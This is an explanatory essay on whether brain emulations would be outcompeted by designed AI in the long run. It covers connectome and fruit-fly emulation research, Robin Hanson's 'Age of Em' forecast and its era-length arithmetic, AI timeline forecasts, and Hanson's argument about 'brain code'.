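# Whether uploaded humans would be outcompeted by designed AI in the long run

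## What the question asks, and how far brain emulation has come

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a human brain into a computer. The copy (an emulation, an upload, or an "em" for short) would model one particular person's brain in enough detail to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. If somebody does, it could do much of the same work as designed AI, which engineers write or train instead of copying from a brain, and the two would compete for the same chips and electricity.

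The question is whether, in the long run, minds that began as people would keep most of the world's work and resources, keep a little, or disappear. The most convenient unit for the long run is the economic doubling, the time in which the world economy doubles in size. A doubling takes about fifteen years today but might take much less in an economy full of digital workers, so doublings are a better measure of change than calendar years.

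### What an emulation is, and what it takes to make one

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that only reproduces the outputs a simulation. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can write in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it has none.

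Engineers build designed AI by choosing an architecture and a training objective, feeding in data and keeping whatever performs well. They can change its size, memory or aims from one version to the next. An emulation instead starts with one person's skills, habits and motives. Its makers need to know how the brain's parts behave and connect, but they don't need to understand how the whole brain thinks. This makes the method attractive, but without that understanding, an emulation might be hard to improve afterwards.

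Making a brain emulation takes three kinds of work. While the brain is alive, researchers record its neurons firing, using electrodes or microscopes that pick up fluorescent markers. After death, they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This yields a connectome, a map of which neuron connects to which. Modellers then write equations for the neurons and for the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), and adjust the numbers in those equations until the model's activity matches the recordings. The model also needs a virtual or robotic body to supply its senses and carry out its movements.

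Researchers have not agreed on what the model must contain. Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report, argues in the essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that it needs at least four things: the wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and chemical signals such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and plasticity (changes in the wiring caused by activity). No existing model of any animal has all four.

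### Four things "outcompeted" can mean

The mildest form of being outcompeted is losing most jobs. Employers could stop hiring emulations because designed AI does the work better, and the emulations could still live comfortably on income from land or shares, as many retired people do now.

In a harsher sense, being outcompeted means falling to a small share of the world's resources. A human-derived mind is an emulation, or a later mind made by changing emulations, so long as much of its structure still comes from a human brain. The human-derived share is the fraction of the world's income or computing resources that goes to such minds. A small share need not mean poverty. If the economy doubled ten times, it would be 1,024 times its present size, and a tenth of one percent of it would about equal everything the world produces now.

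Emulations could also keep their share by changing gradually, for example by gaining better memory or needing less rest, until nothing human is left. The statistics would show no loss until somebody decided that these minds no longer counted as human, and nobody knows exactly where to draw that line.

Emulations could also die out, meaning that no copies run and nobody keeps the files. Unemployment is less likely to lead to this for digital minds than for animals, since storing an emulation costs far less than running it, and its owner could start it again later.

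An argument for one of these often doesn't support another. When used without a qualifier, "outcompeted" will mean the fall in share, where human-derived minds end up with a small fraction because other minds do the same work better or more cheaply.

### Which comes first

If emulations arrive before designed AI, they have the digital economy to themselves for a while. They build up capital and software tools, influence laws, and do the research that eventually produces designed AI, so they have some say over when it appears and what it is for. The economist Robin Hanson assumes this order when he forecasts a long era of emulations.

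If designed AI comes first, emulations will have to look for work that machines already do, in firms built around those machines. Whether anyone makes emulations will then depend on the people who control the AI, or on the AI itself if nobody controls it. But designed AI could also do much of the science that emulation needs, so emulations might arrive sooner than they would have otherwise.

How much the order matters in the long run is less obvious. If human-derived minds start with 99% of total income instead of 1%, the ratio of designed AI's income to theirs starts out about 9,800 times lower. But if designed AI's income grows even slightly faster, that ratio keeps doubling, and a little over thirteen doublings erase the head start. The advantage of coming first lasts only if both incomes grow at the same pace, or if the early arrivals use it to set up something durable, such as property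 law or AI systems whose aims they chose.

### Data is the bottleneck

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Since 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote the field's first roadmap, the effective bandwidth of neural recording has grown about a hundredfold. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main constraint on modellers is now a shortage of data, followed by limited computing power.

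The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and its wiring diagram dates from 1986. According to Schons, a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. There is still no convincing emulation of the worm, because nobody has recorded more than about half of its neurons at once, and even that requires the worm to stay still.

A 2024 project at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 the speed of a real brain. The team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, so researchers could learn very little about any human from the simulation.

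| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | about ten complete maps | about half |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete for both sexes | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain, partly corrected | about 1 million |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, around a millionth of the brain, mostly uncorrected | small samples from patients |

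A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain, and a human brain has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse brain. Mapping a brain's structure should scale up better than recording its activity, because dead tissue can be imaged for as long as necessary, whereas activity must be recorded as it happens in a living brain, through bone and several centimetres of other neurons. Recording every neuron in a mammal's brain looks infeasible for the foreseeable future, so emulating a human brain would require inferring how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do.

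Cost gives more reason for hope, because it has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent projects on small animals. But mammalian neurons are bigger and more tangled, and in rodents, having people correct tracing errors alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. At that price, a human brain would cost $86 trillion. To map one for a billion dollars, the whole process would have to cost about a cent per neuron. Schons thinks software will soon do most of the correcting, and guesses that if work on small animals succeeds first, the first human model will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. Within the margin of error, it could cost ten times as much and take another 20 to 50 years.

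The first human model in that forecast would probably combine data from many brains, so it would be a generic human rather than a copy of any one person. It would not meet the definition of an emulation given above, though most of its structure would still come from human brains. Copying a particular person, including their memories, is a further step, and Schons gives no date for it.

### What the fruit fly shows

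In March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of a San Francisco startup called Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly walking about, grooming itself and eating. A couple of days later the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, followed it with a bigger claim. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and gave it "91% behavior accuracy", without explaining how anyone had measured that. (The post lists Robin Hanson among the company's advisers.)

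The brain in the video is a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, using the connectome of a female fly with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. It is about as simple as such a model can be. As the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains (Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*), every neuron has identical settings, and the strength of each connection is just the number of synapses times one constant for the whole brain. Leaving out a short signalling delay, the voltage V of neuron i follows

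τ · dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − V_rest) + g · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · sⱼ(t)

Here Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, negative if j is inhibitory. The term sⱼ(t) marks when neuron j fires, g is the one constant, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting level. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company joined this brain to a body. When something happens in the virtual world, such as the fly's leg touching sugar, the program switches on the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a few hand-picked neurons, most of which carry commands from brain to body, and turns their activity into orders such as "forward", "left" or "groom". A simulated body with 87 joints carries these out, which changes what the fly senses, and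 the loop starts again.

The trouble is that the body's controllers had learned to walk by imitating real flies before anyone attached a brain. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a trivial script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the connectome and the video would look much the same. A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, the insect version of a spinal cord, to turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon's fly has none of them.

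An experiment later in the year strengthened the objection. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) and three colleagues at the University of Washington linked the connectome of a roundworm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The virtual body walked like a fly, so lifelike movement is very weak evidence that the brain model behind it is faithful.

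The fly work still shows that wiring alone carries a surprising amount of information. Before Eon gave it a body, Shiu's model predicted which neurons respond to sugar, and its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. Eon's write-up is also much more careful than the announcement. In it, Eon calls the visual activity in the video "somewhat decorative" and denies that the demonstration proves structure is enough.

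In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced in *A connectomics milestone* the connectome of a male fly, which maps the brain and nerve cord together and contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A map of a female fly with a nerve cord also exists. Even with AI doing most of the tracing, the male connectome took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, published by MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the work. Januszewski and Jain, whose team at Google built the tracing software, write that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

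Within days, hobbyists had the male connectome playing Doom and Super Mario 64, though TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) describes a clip in which Mario keeps flying into a wall. Mineault read the publicly available code for such demonstrations and found that most never run a full loop from sensation through the connectome to movement. The fly that "plays" the rhythm game Beat Saber is overtrained on a single track and makes little use of what it sees. In other projects, the performance comes mainly from a flexible trained program added on top of the connectome.

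A more serious attempt came in November from the Janelia research campus in Virginia. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* for the newspaper China Science Daily, described a model that links each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that drive it. When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to turn, neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord showed activity similar to that of living flies. This is a much better test than a video because it compares neural activity.

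Even a complete connectome gives only the number of synapses between two neurons, not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the cells. Flies are the easy case because their brains are wired much alike from one animal to the next and the wiring drives function. In the mammalian cortex, as Mineault notes, much of the function comes from learning, so a model based on wiring alone may work far less well for a person than for a fly.

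### Why a model without plasticity cannot learn

Andregg concedes that the uploaded fly has no plasticity rules and cannot form long-term memories. In the equation above, experience enters through the firing terms s and changes the voltages V, which decay within a fraction of a second if nothing keeps the activity going. Loops of neurons can hold a pattern for longer, which gives a sort of working memory. But experience doesn't change the connection strengths, g times A, so once the activity has died down, a fly that found sugar on the left will behave exactly as if it had never found any.

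An animal's synapses change in response to activity, so a model that learns needs an extra rule giving the change in each Aᵢⱼ as a function of recent activity. One of the Doom projects stimulates two dopamine neurons as a punishment signal whenever the player takes damage. The model can learn from this signal only if such a rule uses it to change the connections. A scan of dead tissue won't supply the rule, because it records the connection strengths at one moment, not how they were changing. Researchers have started to work on this problem. Januszewski and Jain report that their team helped combine a partial connectome of the elephantnose fish with other data to model how one of its circuits learns.

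Plasticity matters a great deal to the economic question. A human emulation without it would know everything its original knew on the day of the scan but would forget each morning's instructions by the afternoon, so very few employers would want it at any price.

### Designed AI is arriving first

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people in February and March 2025 what kind of digital mind would come first. They were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people with no specific expertise. The median estimates were 50% for a machine-learning system, 15% for a brain simulation, 10% for some other kind of system, and 20% for no digital mind ever being created. Excluding the "never" answers, the average estimates were about 61% for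 machine learning and 23% for brain simulation.

These numbers probably understate designed AI's lead, because the survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and an AI doesn't need subjective experience to take over a job. Respondents thought brain simulations were more likely than machine learning to be capable of such experience in principle (88% against 70%), but they still expected machine learning to produce a digital mind first, largely because it has more funding and is progressing faster. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample leans towards people who take digital minds seriously, but there is no obvious reason that would favour one kind of digital mind over the other.

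Capability is better compared through forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field as of early 2026. Prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AI that can do most economically valuable work in the 2030s. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for a stricter standard, machines that beat humans at every task. Estimates of all kinds have been moving earlier. Schons's estimate of the late 2040s for a generic human brain model is optimistic, and the model could take decades longer. Designed AI already does paid work, some of it on brains. It traces the neurons in the connectomes, and the programmer behind the Super Mario fly says a GPT model wrote all of the code.

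So designed AI will come first unless something like a worldwide halt to its development or a research dead end prevents it. Survey respondents raised both possibilities. Emulations therefore lose the head start and the chance to decide when designed AI appears. The growth rates are still unknown, and by the arithmetic above they matter more in the long run than the head start. Whether an emulation built in 2060 is cheaper than designed AI at some kinds of work, can improve itself, or is useful as part of a larger system doesn't depend on which came first. It is also unknown how much property emulations would hold. People who upload may already own a good deal, so emulations that enter the labour market late could still have invested early.

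Hanson's forecast assumes that brain emulation will arrive before human-level designed AI, which now looks unlikely. Its most useful conclusions are those that would still hold if designed AI came first.

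## Hanson's forecast of how long an emulation era would last

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the fullest forecast of an economy run by emulations. It assumes that cheap emulations arrive within about a century, while designed AI is still less than halfway to human level, and uses ordinary economics to predict what follows. An employer can train one emulation for a job and copy it a million times, so skilled workers stop being scarce. Wages fall until almost all are within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. Most workers are copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the jobs, and the typical one runs about a thousand times faster than a human. Biological humans can't compete for work and mostly live on their investments. The economy doubles every month or so, mainly because the number of emulations keeps growing.

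Hanson's argument for monthly doubling, in *When will computers be smarter than humans*, starts from the fact that a typical factory today produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. If factories could make everything they need, the economy could already double that fast. But they can't make workers, who take decades to grow up. Emulations would remove this limit, and so would any other AI that could replace human workers at the same price.

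### Where the ten doublings come from

Some critics objected that designed AI would arrive within hours of the first emulations, making the era in between too short to be worth a book. Hanson answered with a calculation that starts from how far designed AI still has to go. He had asked experienced AI researchers how much progress their own subfields had made in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human ability, according to *Book Review*, Scott Alexander's 2016 essay on Hanson's book. At that pace, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years in total, and Hanson's example uses 300.

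He then converts the years into economic doublings. Three centuries at fifteen years per doubling is twenty doublings. If emulations arrive halfway through, ten are left. At one a month, those ten take ten months. In general, if designed AI is R years from human level at today's pace when emulations arrive, and the new economy doubles in a time d, then

length of the era = (R ÷ 15 years) × d

With R at 150 years and d at one month, this gives ten months.

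Hanson's forecast depends on converting years into economic doublings. He reasons that economies grow mainly through innovation, so when an economy doubles, abilities have roughly doubled across all its sectors. If AI research keeps its usual pace relative to the rest of the economy, faster growth speeds it up by the same factor as everything else. Designed AI would then arrive in far fewer years, but after the same number of doublings.

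Hanson considers ways his estimate of ten doublings could be wrong. Engineers could study the circuits of emulations and use what they learned to build AI. He doubts that this would even double the pace of AI research, because programmers often learn little from reading somebody else's tangled code, but if it did, at least five doublings would remain. The estimate could also be too low, because half of the growth might come from building more hardware and running more copies, and only half from innovation. The economy would then double twice for every step of innovation, and ten doublings would become twenty. He also expects computer hardware to improve more slowly than it used to, which would slow AI research a bit further. At a month per doubling, five to twenty doublings would take five to twenty months.

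Hanson also reaches an estimate of about ten doublings by a different argument in the book's *Introduction*. He counts seven to ten doublings in each of the three human eras so far. A doubling took about 250,000 years in the foraging era and 1,000 years in the farming era, and it takes 15 years in the industrial era. If the next era follows the pattern, it will also end after about ten doublings. He admits that the pattern is poorly understood and rests on only a few data points. The argument also doesn't depend on how hard designed AI is to build. It would apply just as well to an era run by designed AI, so it can't show that the workers in the next era will be human-derived.

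### Short by the calendar, long for those living in it

A mind running at a thousand times human speed experiences about 83 years in a month, so ten months of calendar time is about 830 years for a typical emulation. Hanson rounds this up to at least ten centuries because he expects emulations to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling of the economy, so that what they learned when young stays useful until they retire. That is about as long as the time between the Middle Ages and the present, which leaves plenty of time for customs, laws and religions to change.

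Concrete still sets and chemicals still react at the same rate, however fast emulations think. Alexander calculates that an hour's flight from New York to Los Angeles would feel like forty days to an emulation running at the typical speed, and Hanson expects the whole era to take place on Earth because travel to other planets would be intolerably slow. So a subjective millennium has room for a lot of thinking and talking, but only ten months of building and physical experiments.

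For the long-run question, the number of doublings matters more than either kind of time. Even ten doublings would give the emulations only a head start, which faster-growing rivals could erase.

Hanson writes in the *Introduction* that the emulation era may be over in "a year or two", after which the economy might switch to a still faster mode of growth, perhaps doubling in hours. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he said that something else may follow the era, "I know not what". He repeated the timing in *AI Risk Again* (2023), a blog post about the alarm over chatbots, where he expects a transition lasting about a decade, at some point in the next few centuries, after which the economy doubles every few months or faster. Another transition might plausibly follow "within a year or two". By 2023, though, he said only that AI would probably drive the first transition, "perhaps in the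 form of brain emulations, but perhaps also in more alien forms".

In a comment under Alexander's review, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI progress, wrote that if superhuman designed AI appears after two years of emulations, the scenario is "very incomplete" because it leaves out whether something less human replaces the emulations too. The era-length calculation doesn't settle that question. It gives only the date when designed AI catches up, and the human-derived share after that depends on other things, such as whether the structure evolved in human brains stays useful once designed AI has matured.

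*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) questions what justifies extending the historical pattern. It argues that we should judge AI as we would judge whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York could wipe out humanity, by studying what it does rather than the history of economic growth. A reply below the post, apparently from Hanson, objects that the post offers no other way to estimate the rates. That objection is fair, but it gives no reason to put much trust in three data points.

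### Would emulated researchers build designed AI at once?

Hanson states the objection in its most extreme form. Suppose a million copies of top AI researchers, each a hundred times as good as the average, run at a million times human speed. Until now the world has had perhaps a thousand average AI researchers at a time. The new team would be a hundred billion times as productive and would do three centuries of their work in a tenth of a second. The reward would be so large that somebody would surely fund the team.

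Hanson replies that an emulation running a million times faster costs at least a million times as much, so the team would cost at least as much as a trillion workers at human speed. The economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford that. Other fields could also hire fast researchers, unless they depend on slow physical processes, so AI research would not advance much faster than the rest of the economy. He also doubts that the copies would be a hundred times as good as average. Some researchers do publish far more than others, but much of the gap is visible only in hindsight, and copies of a star researcher might do nothing remarkable on other problems.

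The rest of Hanson's reply concerns diminishing returns. He says that most useful innovation doesn't come from formal research, and that where people have measured the effect of adding researchers, progress grows roughly as the square root of their number, so four times as many researchers would make about twice as much progress. If progress grew in proportion to the number of researchers, countries that spend more on research should grow much faster than others, and he sees little sign that they do.

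Hanson's forecast needs both the square root and the cost argument, which work well together. The square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and at 316,000 times today's pace, three centuries of work would take around eight hours. That is much longer than a tenth of a second, but still too short to be an era.

Suppose 150 years of AI research remain at the pace of a thousand researchers, and somebody wants to finish it in a month. Research would have to go 1,800 times faster. If progress were proportional to effort, that would take 1.8 million workers at human speed, or 1,800 emulations at the typical thousandfold speed, which an early emulation economy could easily spare. Under the square-root rule, it would take 1,800 squared times as many researchers, or about 3.2 billion workers, which is close to the entire human workforce today and more than an early emulation economy could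 spare. After five doublings, though, half of the research would be done, and finishing the remaining 75 years' worth in a month would take about 800 million workers. If the economy had started with as much labour as the world has today, it would by then have the equivalent of over a hundred billion workers, so the project would use less than one percent of them. On these numbers, a determined effort could end the era after about six doublings instead of ten.

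Hanson's reply is decent if designed AI really has that far to go. Its weakest point is that he treats faster researchers as equivalent to more researchers. Researchers in a large group each get less done partly because they duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. One researcher who thinks a thousand times faster has fewer of these problems, though the experiments may still take as long as before.

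The evidence on returns to research is also less settled than he suggests. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study by Fort and coauthors of more than four decades of data on American businesses. The study found that, if anything, firms got more ideas per research dollar over time, and they remained about as good at turning ideas into growth. This counts against the view that research is steadily becoming less productive. It is weaker evidence about what happens when one field suddenly gets thousands of times more researchers, since no firm has tried that.

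### Two reviews from 2016

Alexander liked the book but not its case that emulations would come first. In published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, the estimate for human-level AI was less than fifty years. Hanson set these surveys aside in favour of his own conversations, yet for emulation he relied on a few optimistic futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, consulted no neuroscientist about the date. The book also claims that increasing research funding produces a much less than proportionate increase in progress. The passage Alexander checked for this claim cited a study of government spending on crop research, a field very different from AI.

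Alexander also argued from the history of technology, and this objection to Hanson's timing has held up better than the others. Engineers have usually built their own design long before they could copy the biological one. Cars run on combustion engines, not artificial muscle, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane didn't flap its wings, and power stations don't imitate the way cells burn sugar. In 2016 AI programs could beat chess grandmasters, while emulation researchers were still struggling to get a simulated worm to wriggle properly.

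The other review, *AGI Timelines* (2016), on the blog Bayesian Investor, is more favorable to Hanson's method. The blogger argues that forecasters do go wrong by trusting the inside details of their own case, and that asking experts about past progress is a reasonable way to correct for this. The blogger also notes that elsewhere in the book Hanson cites a second paper on research returns, which covers all research spending in thirty countries, though it is hard to say how much either paper shows about AI.

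The blogger mainly criticizes Hanson's use of the typical subfield. If vision, language and planning must each reach human level before AI as a whole does, the pace of the typical subfield is a sensible guide, and slow subfields may matter even more. But if the subfields are rival methods for producing intelligence, most can fail without delaying human-level AI, because one good method makes the others obsolete. The blogger's example was neural networks, which were already overtaking genetic algorithms, programs that breed solutions by mutation and selection. Hanson used "subfield" in both senses, but the second was the one that mattered, because neural networks have since produced language models.

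*AGI Timelines* also disputes the claim that emulations would less than double the pace of AI research. One economist estimates that 40 extra IQ points raise a country's productivity by half. AI research presumably depends on intelligence more than truck driving does, so the intelligence of a workforce copied from very able people could by itself more than double the pace. The emulations' speed and what people learned from experimenting on them could increase it further. Hanson also expects progress in AI software to slow down along with hardware, but he bases this on one paper, which showed that the two improved at similar rates but not that either caused the other.

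The blogger ended up giving Hanson "maybe a 15% chance" of being basically right about when designed AI would arrive, granting his assumptions about emulations. The blogger adds that the book would still be valuable if an emulation-dominated world lasted even one subjective decade, which is less than four days at a thousand times human speed.

### What Hanson has said since

Hanson still expects human-level AI to take a long time. In an undated interview from the time when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were making news, he put his median date for it at about 2150 and was "pretty sure" that it wouldn't come within thirty years. He thought emulations "a bit more likely" than language models to get there first. He had already lived through an earlier wave of excitement about AI, when the demonstrations impressed him so much that he quit graduate school in 1983 to work on it. He prefers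 to judge AI's progress by its share of what is paid for work. Far more is paid for human labor than for machines, more for machines than for computers, and more for computers than for AI. He would start to worry once AI's share became large.

Show notes for a podcast interview with Hanson, in The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*, list "full human level AI in the next 60-90 years" among the topics. That would be decades earlier than 2150, but one line in a list of topics is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

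In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson raises his estimate that *The Age of Em* will prove a useful guide from at least 5% to 80%, and offers to bet on it. He would win if, within an agreed number of doublings after emulations become as cheap as the median human worker, more than an agreed share of the world's income went to pay for emulations. He thinks the book would remain relevant even if that share were only 10%. He could still win if designed AI arrived decades before emulations. But his claim is about how useful emulations would be alongside designed AI, and his calculation of how long the era would last does not support it.

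### The calculation with present inputs

The most important input to Hanson's forecast is when human-level AI will arrive, and he once gave a reason not to worry that it would be soon. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that if progress is fairly smooth and nobody knows how far there is to go, there is good reason to doubt that we are, say, five years from human-level AI rather than halfway there. Forecasts that human-level AI is five years away are now common.

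In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recorded a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, another AI forecaster. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of people who had just shortened their timelines, reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also covers the many sceptics, but they have the worse recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months and found that AI experts had underestimated progress and the best general forecasters had underestimated it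 even more. The people who overestimated it were mostly heads of AI companies, and they were only slightly too optimistic.

The table puts several dates into Hanson's formula, keeping his monthly doubling and the typical thousandfold speed.

| Case | AI progress left, at today's pace | Doublings left | Calendar time | Time for a typical emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original calculation | 150 years | 10 | 10 months | about 830 years |
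| Designed AI due in 2150, emulations in 2050 | 100 years | 6.7 | under 7 months | about 560 years |
| Designed AI due in 2040, emulations today | 14 years | 0.9 | 4 weeks | about 78 years |
| Designed AI five years off when emulations arrive | 5 years | 0.3 | 10 days | about 28 years |
| Designed AI already there | none | 0 | none | none |

Even if cheap emulations were on sale today, they would have less than one doubling to themselves before Erdil's date. If they arrived five years before that date, they would have ten days, which is less than one full career at the typical speed. The last row is the most likely, because an optimistic date for the first generic model of a human brain is the late 2040s. In that case, there would be no era in which emulations do the world's work because nothing else can.

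Hanson assumed that designed AI would be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrived, and that assumption failed. It relied on AI research keeping its past pace relative to the economy as a whole. The ten years since the book came out are two-thirds of an economic doubling. If reaching human level takes twenty doublings, AI should have come about a thirtieth of the way in that time. It has obviously come much further, and the rest of the economy hasn't sped up to match. Hanson had argued against one field pulling so far ahead of the others, even in an economy full of emulated researchers.

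Returns may still be diminishing, since AI companies have spent far more money to get this progress. The forecast's claims about monthly doublings and how emulations would experience time are untested, because no economy has workers who can be copied.

The growth argument that shortens emulations' head start over designed AI would also shorten designed AI's head start if it came first, because the argument doesn't depend on what kind of mind runs the factories. If designed AI reaches human level and the economy starts to double every month, emulation might still be 25 years away at today's pace. By Hanson's conversion, 25 years is less than two doublings, so emulations would arrive within two months. If emulation were 75 years away, it would take five months.

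That holds only if emulation research keeps up with the rest of the economy, but fields can progress at very different rates, as AI's progress has just shown. Emulation could easily fall behind, because it depends on imaging tissue and recording living brains, slow physical work that fast thinkers can't speed up much. The main commercial reason to develop emulations, a shortage of workers, would also be gone. Somebody would have to want emulations for their own sake, or find work that emulations would still do better or more cheaply than designed AI.

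## Hanson's argument that brain code would keep some of the work

Hanson thinks such work would exist for a long time, even with designed AI running on the same machines. He calls the evolved and learned structure in human brains "brain code", treats it as a kind of software, and asks where it would outperform the software that people write.

Today brain code runs only in brains, which hardly improve, while other software runs on computers, which improve quickly. Emulation would let both run on the same chips. Hanson argues in *How Does Brain Code Differ?* that designers would then pick whichever code does each task at the lowest cost, and that in a competitive world those choices may be the main factor in how much of the work human-derived code keeps. He sometimes met people who thought it obvious that brain code couldn't compete well anywhere, but they rarely explained why.

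### Why brain code might age better

Programmers manage complicated software mainly through abstraction and modularity. Abstraction replaces several similar pieces of code with a single more general one. Modularity limits how much the pieces depend on each other, so that changing one requires fewer changes elsewhere. Programmers who need something new look for existing code to adapt and, if they find none, write it from scratch. Because computer memory is cheap, they don't have to shorten or reorganize existing code. Hanson thinks the resulting code is very modular but not very well organized.

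Evolution could not start new software in an empty file, as programmers can. Brain tissue takes up space and burns energy, and because evolution never separated software from hardware, limits on tissue also limited software. A new ability required more tissue, the loss of an old ability, or a more compact way of representing what the brain already did. Hanson thinks evolution spent eons finding such representations, and that brain code is therefore better integrated and more abstract than anything programmers write, though less modular.

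He uses this to explain why software "rots". As programmers adapt a program to new conditions, it becomes more fragile and harder to change, until starting again is cheaper. Most programs in use today are not edited versions of the first program that did the job. Brains rot too, in that people become less flexible with age, but Hanson sees little sign of rot in the older, evolved systems that do the learning. According to the show notes for *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), a podcast interview, he still argues that reorganizing a large program only delays its end. He extends the point to companies, noting that half of the S&P 500 wasn't on the list twenty years ago.

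The comparison with brains is weaker than it looks. Rot, as Hanson defines it, comes from repeated changes, and the brain's learning systems have never changed nearly as fast as software does. These systems may have lasted because they evolved slowly.

Hanson also had to defend the claim that brains are tangled. In an email exchange in *Critical take on The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), he compared the brain to decades-old financial software that survives only in machine-readable form. His critic, Rafal Smigrodzki, replied that brains are modular, since a few hundred electrodes and some signal processing can bypass the cerebellum and the spinal cord and still move a limb. Smigrodzki also argued that the brain grows most of its detailed structure from a few principles and a lot of input. Hanson answered that one example didn't show brains to be more modular than typical software, and that nobody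 knew the principles to be few.

Hanson is right that limb movement is weak evidence about the parts of the brain that do most paid work. But his answer also weakens his own theory, because if brain code is too tangled to read, nobody can check that it is well organized.

### Which tasks would go to which code

According to *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, artificial code should outcompete emulations at small, simple tasks, because an emulation has to run a whole brain even to add up a column of figures. It should also win where a short step-by-step procedure is enough, and where many parts of a system have to exchange precise messages quickly over distances larger than a brain.

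Fast-changing tasks also favor artificial code. When a task changes, somebody has to write new code anyway, so it hardly matters that the old code rots. Brain code should do better on stable, long-lasting tasks and on tasks that require considering many other things. Hanson adds that some tasks are "tangled", meaning they sit near the center of a network of tasks that must fit together. A single large, integrated mind should handle these better than a collection of modules.

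In a company, low-level work tends to be narrow and to change quickly, while senior managers deal with broader and more stable questions. Hanson therefore expects brain code to handle the broader questions and artificial code to handle the details. He also expects whichever kind of code has done a task lately to have an advantage, because it has had more investment and works more easily with neighboring tasks that use the same kind. Brain code that did a cluster of connected jobs would be hard to replace.

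Hanson grants that artificial code may eventually become as well integrated as brain code. But he thinks that if emulations come first, the descendants of brain code may have improved further by then.

### The argument from variety

Hanson's other argument would apply even if his account of evolution were wrong, and it contributed to his 80% estimate that *The Age of Em* will be a useful guide. Some new technologies replace old ones almost completely. Most driving is on asphalt, although a lot of road is still gravel, and air conditioning has replaced fans and thick walls in most buildings in rich, hot places. Other new technologies leave many uses for the old ones. People still walk even though they have cars and aeroplanes, and still build with wood even though they have steel.

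The difference, Hanson says, depends on how large the new technology's average advantage is compared with how much that advantage varies. A simple model shows what this implies. Suppose the advantage follows a bell curve across all uses, weighted by income, with average m and standard deviation s. The old technology keeps the uses in which the advantage is negative, so

share kept = Φ(−m ÷ s)

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the average advantage is one standard deviation, the old technology keeps 16% of the work. At two it keeps 2%, and at three about a tenth of one percent.

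Hanson expects s to be large, because mental tasks vary enormously, as do people and programs. Much of m today comes from hardware, which favors computers on nearly every task. Emulation would remove that part, so he expects emulations to win back some jobs that humans had recently lost to machines.

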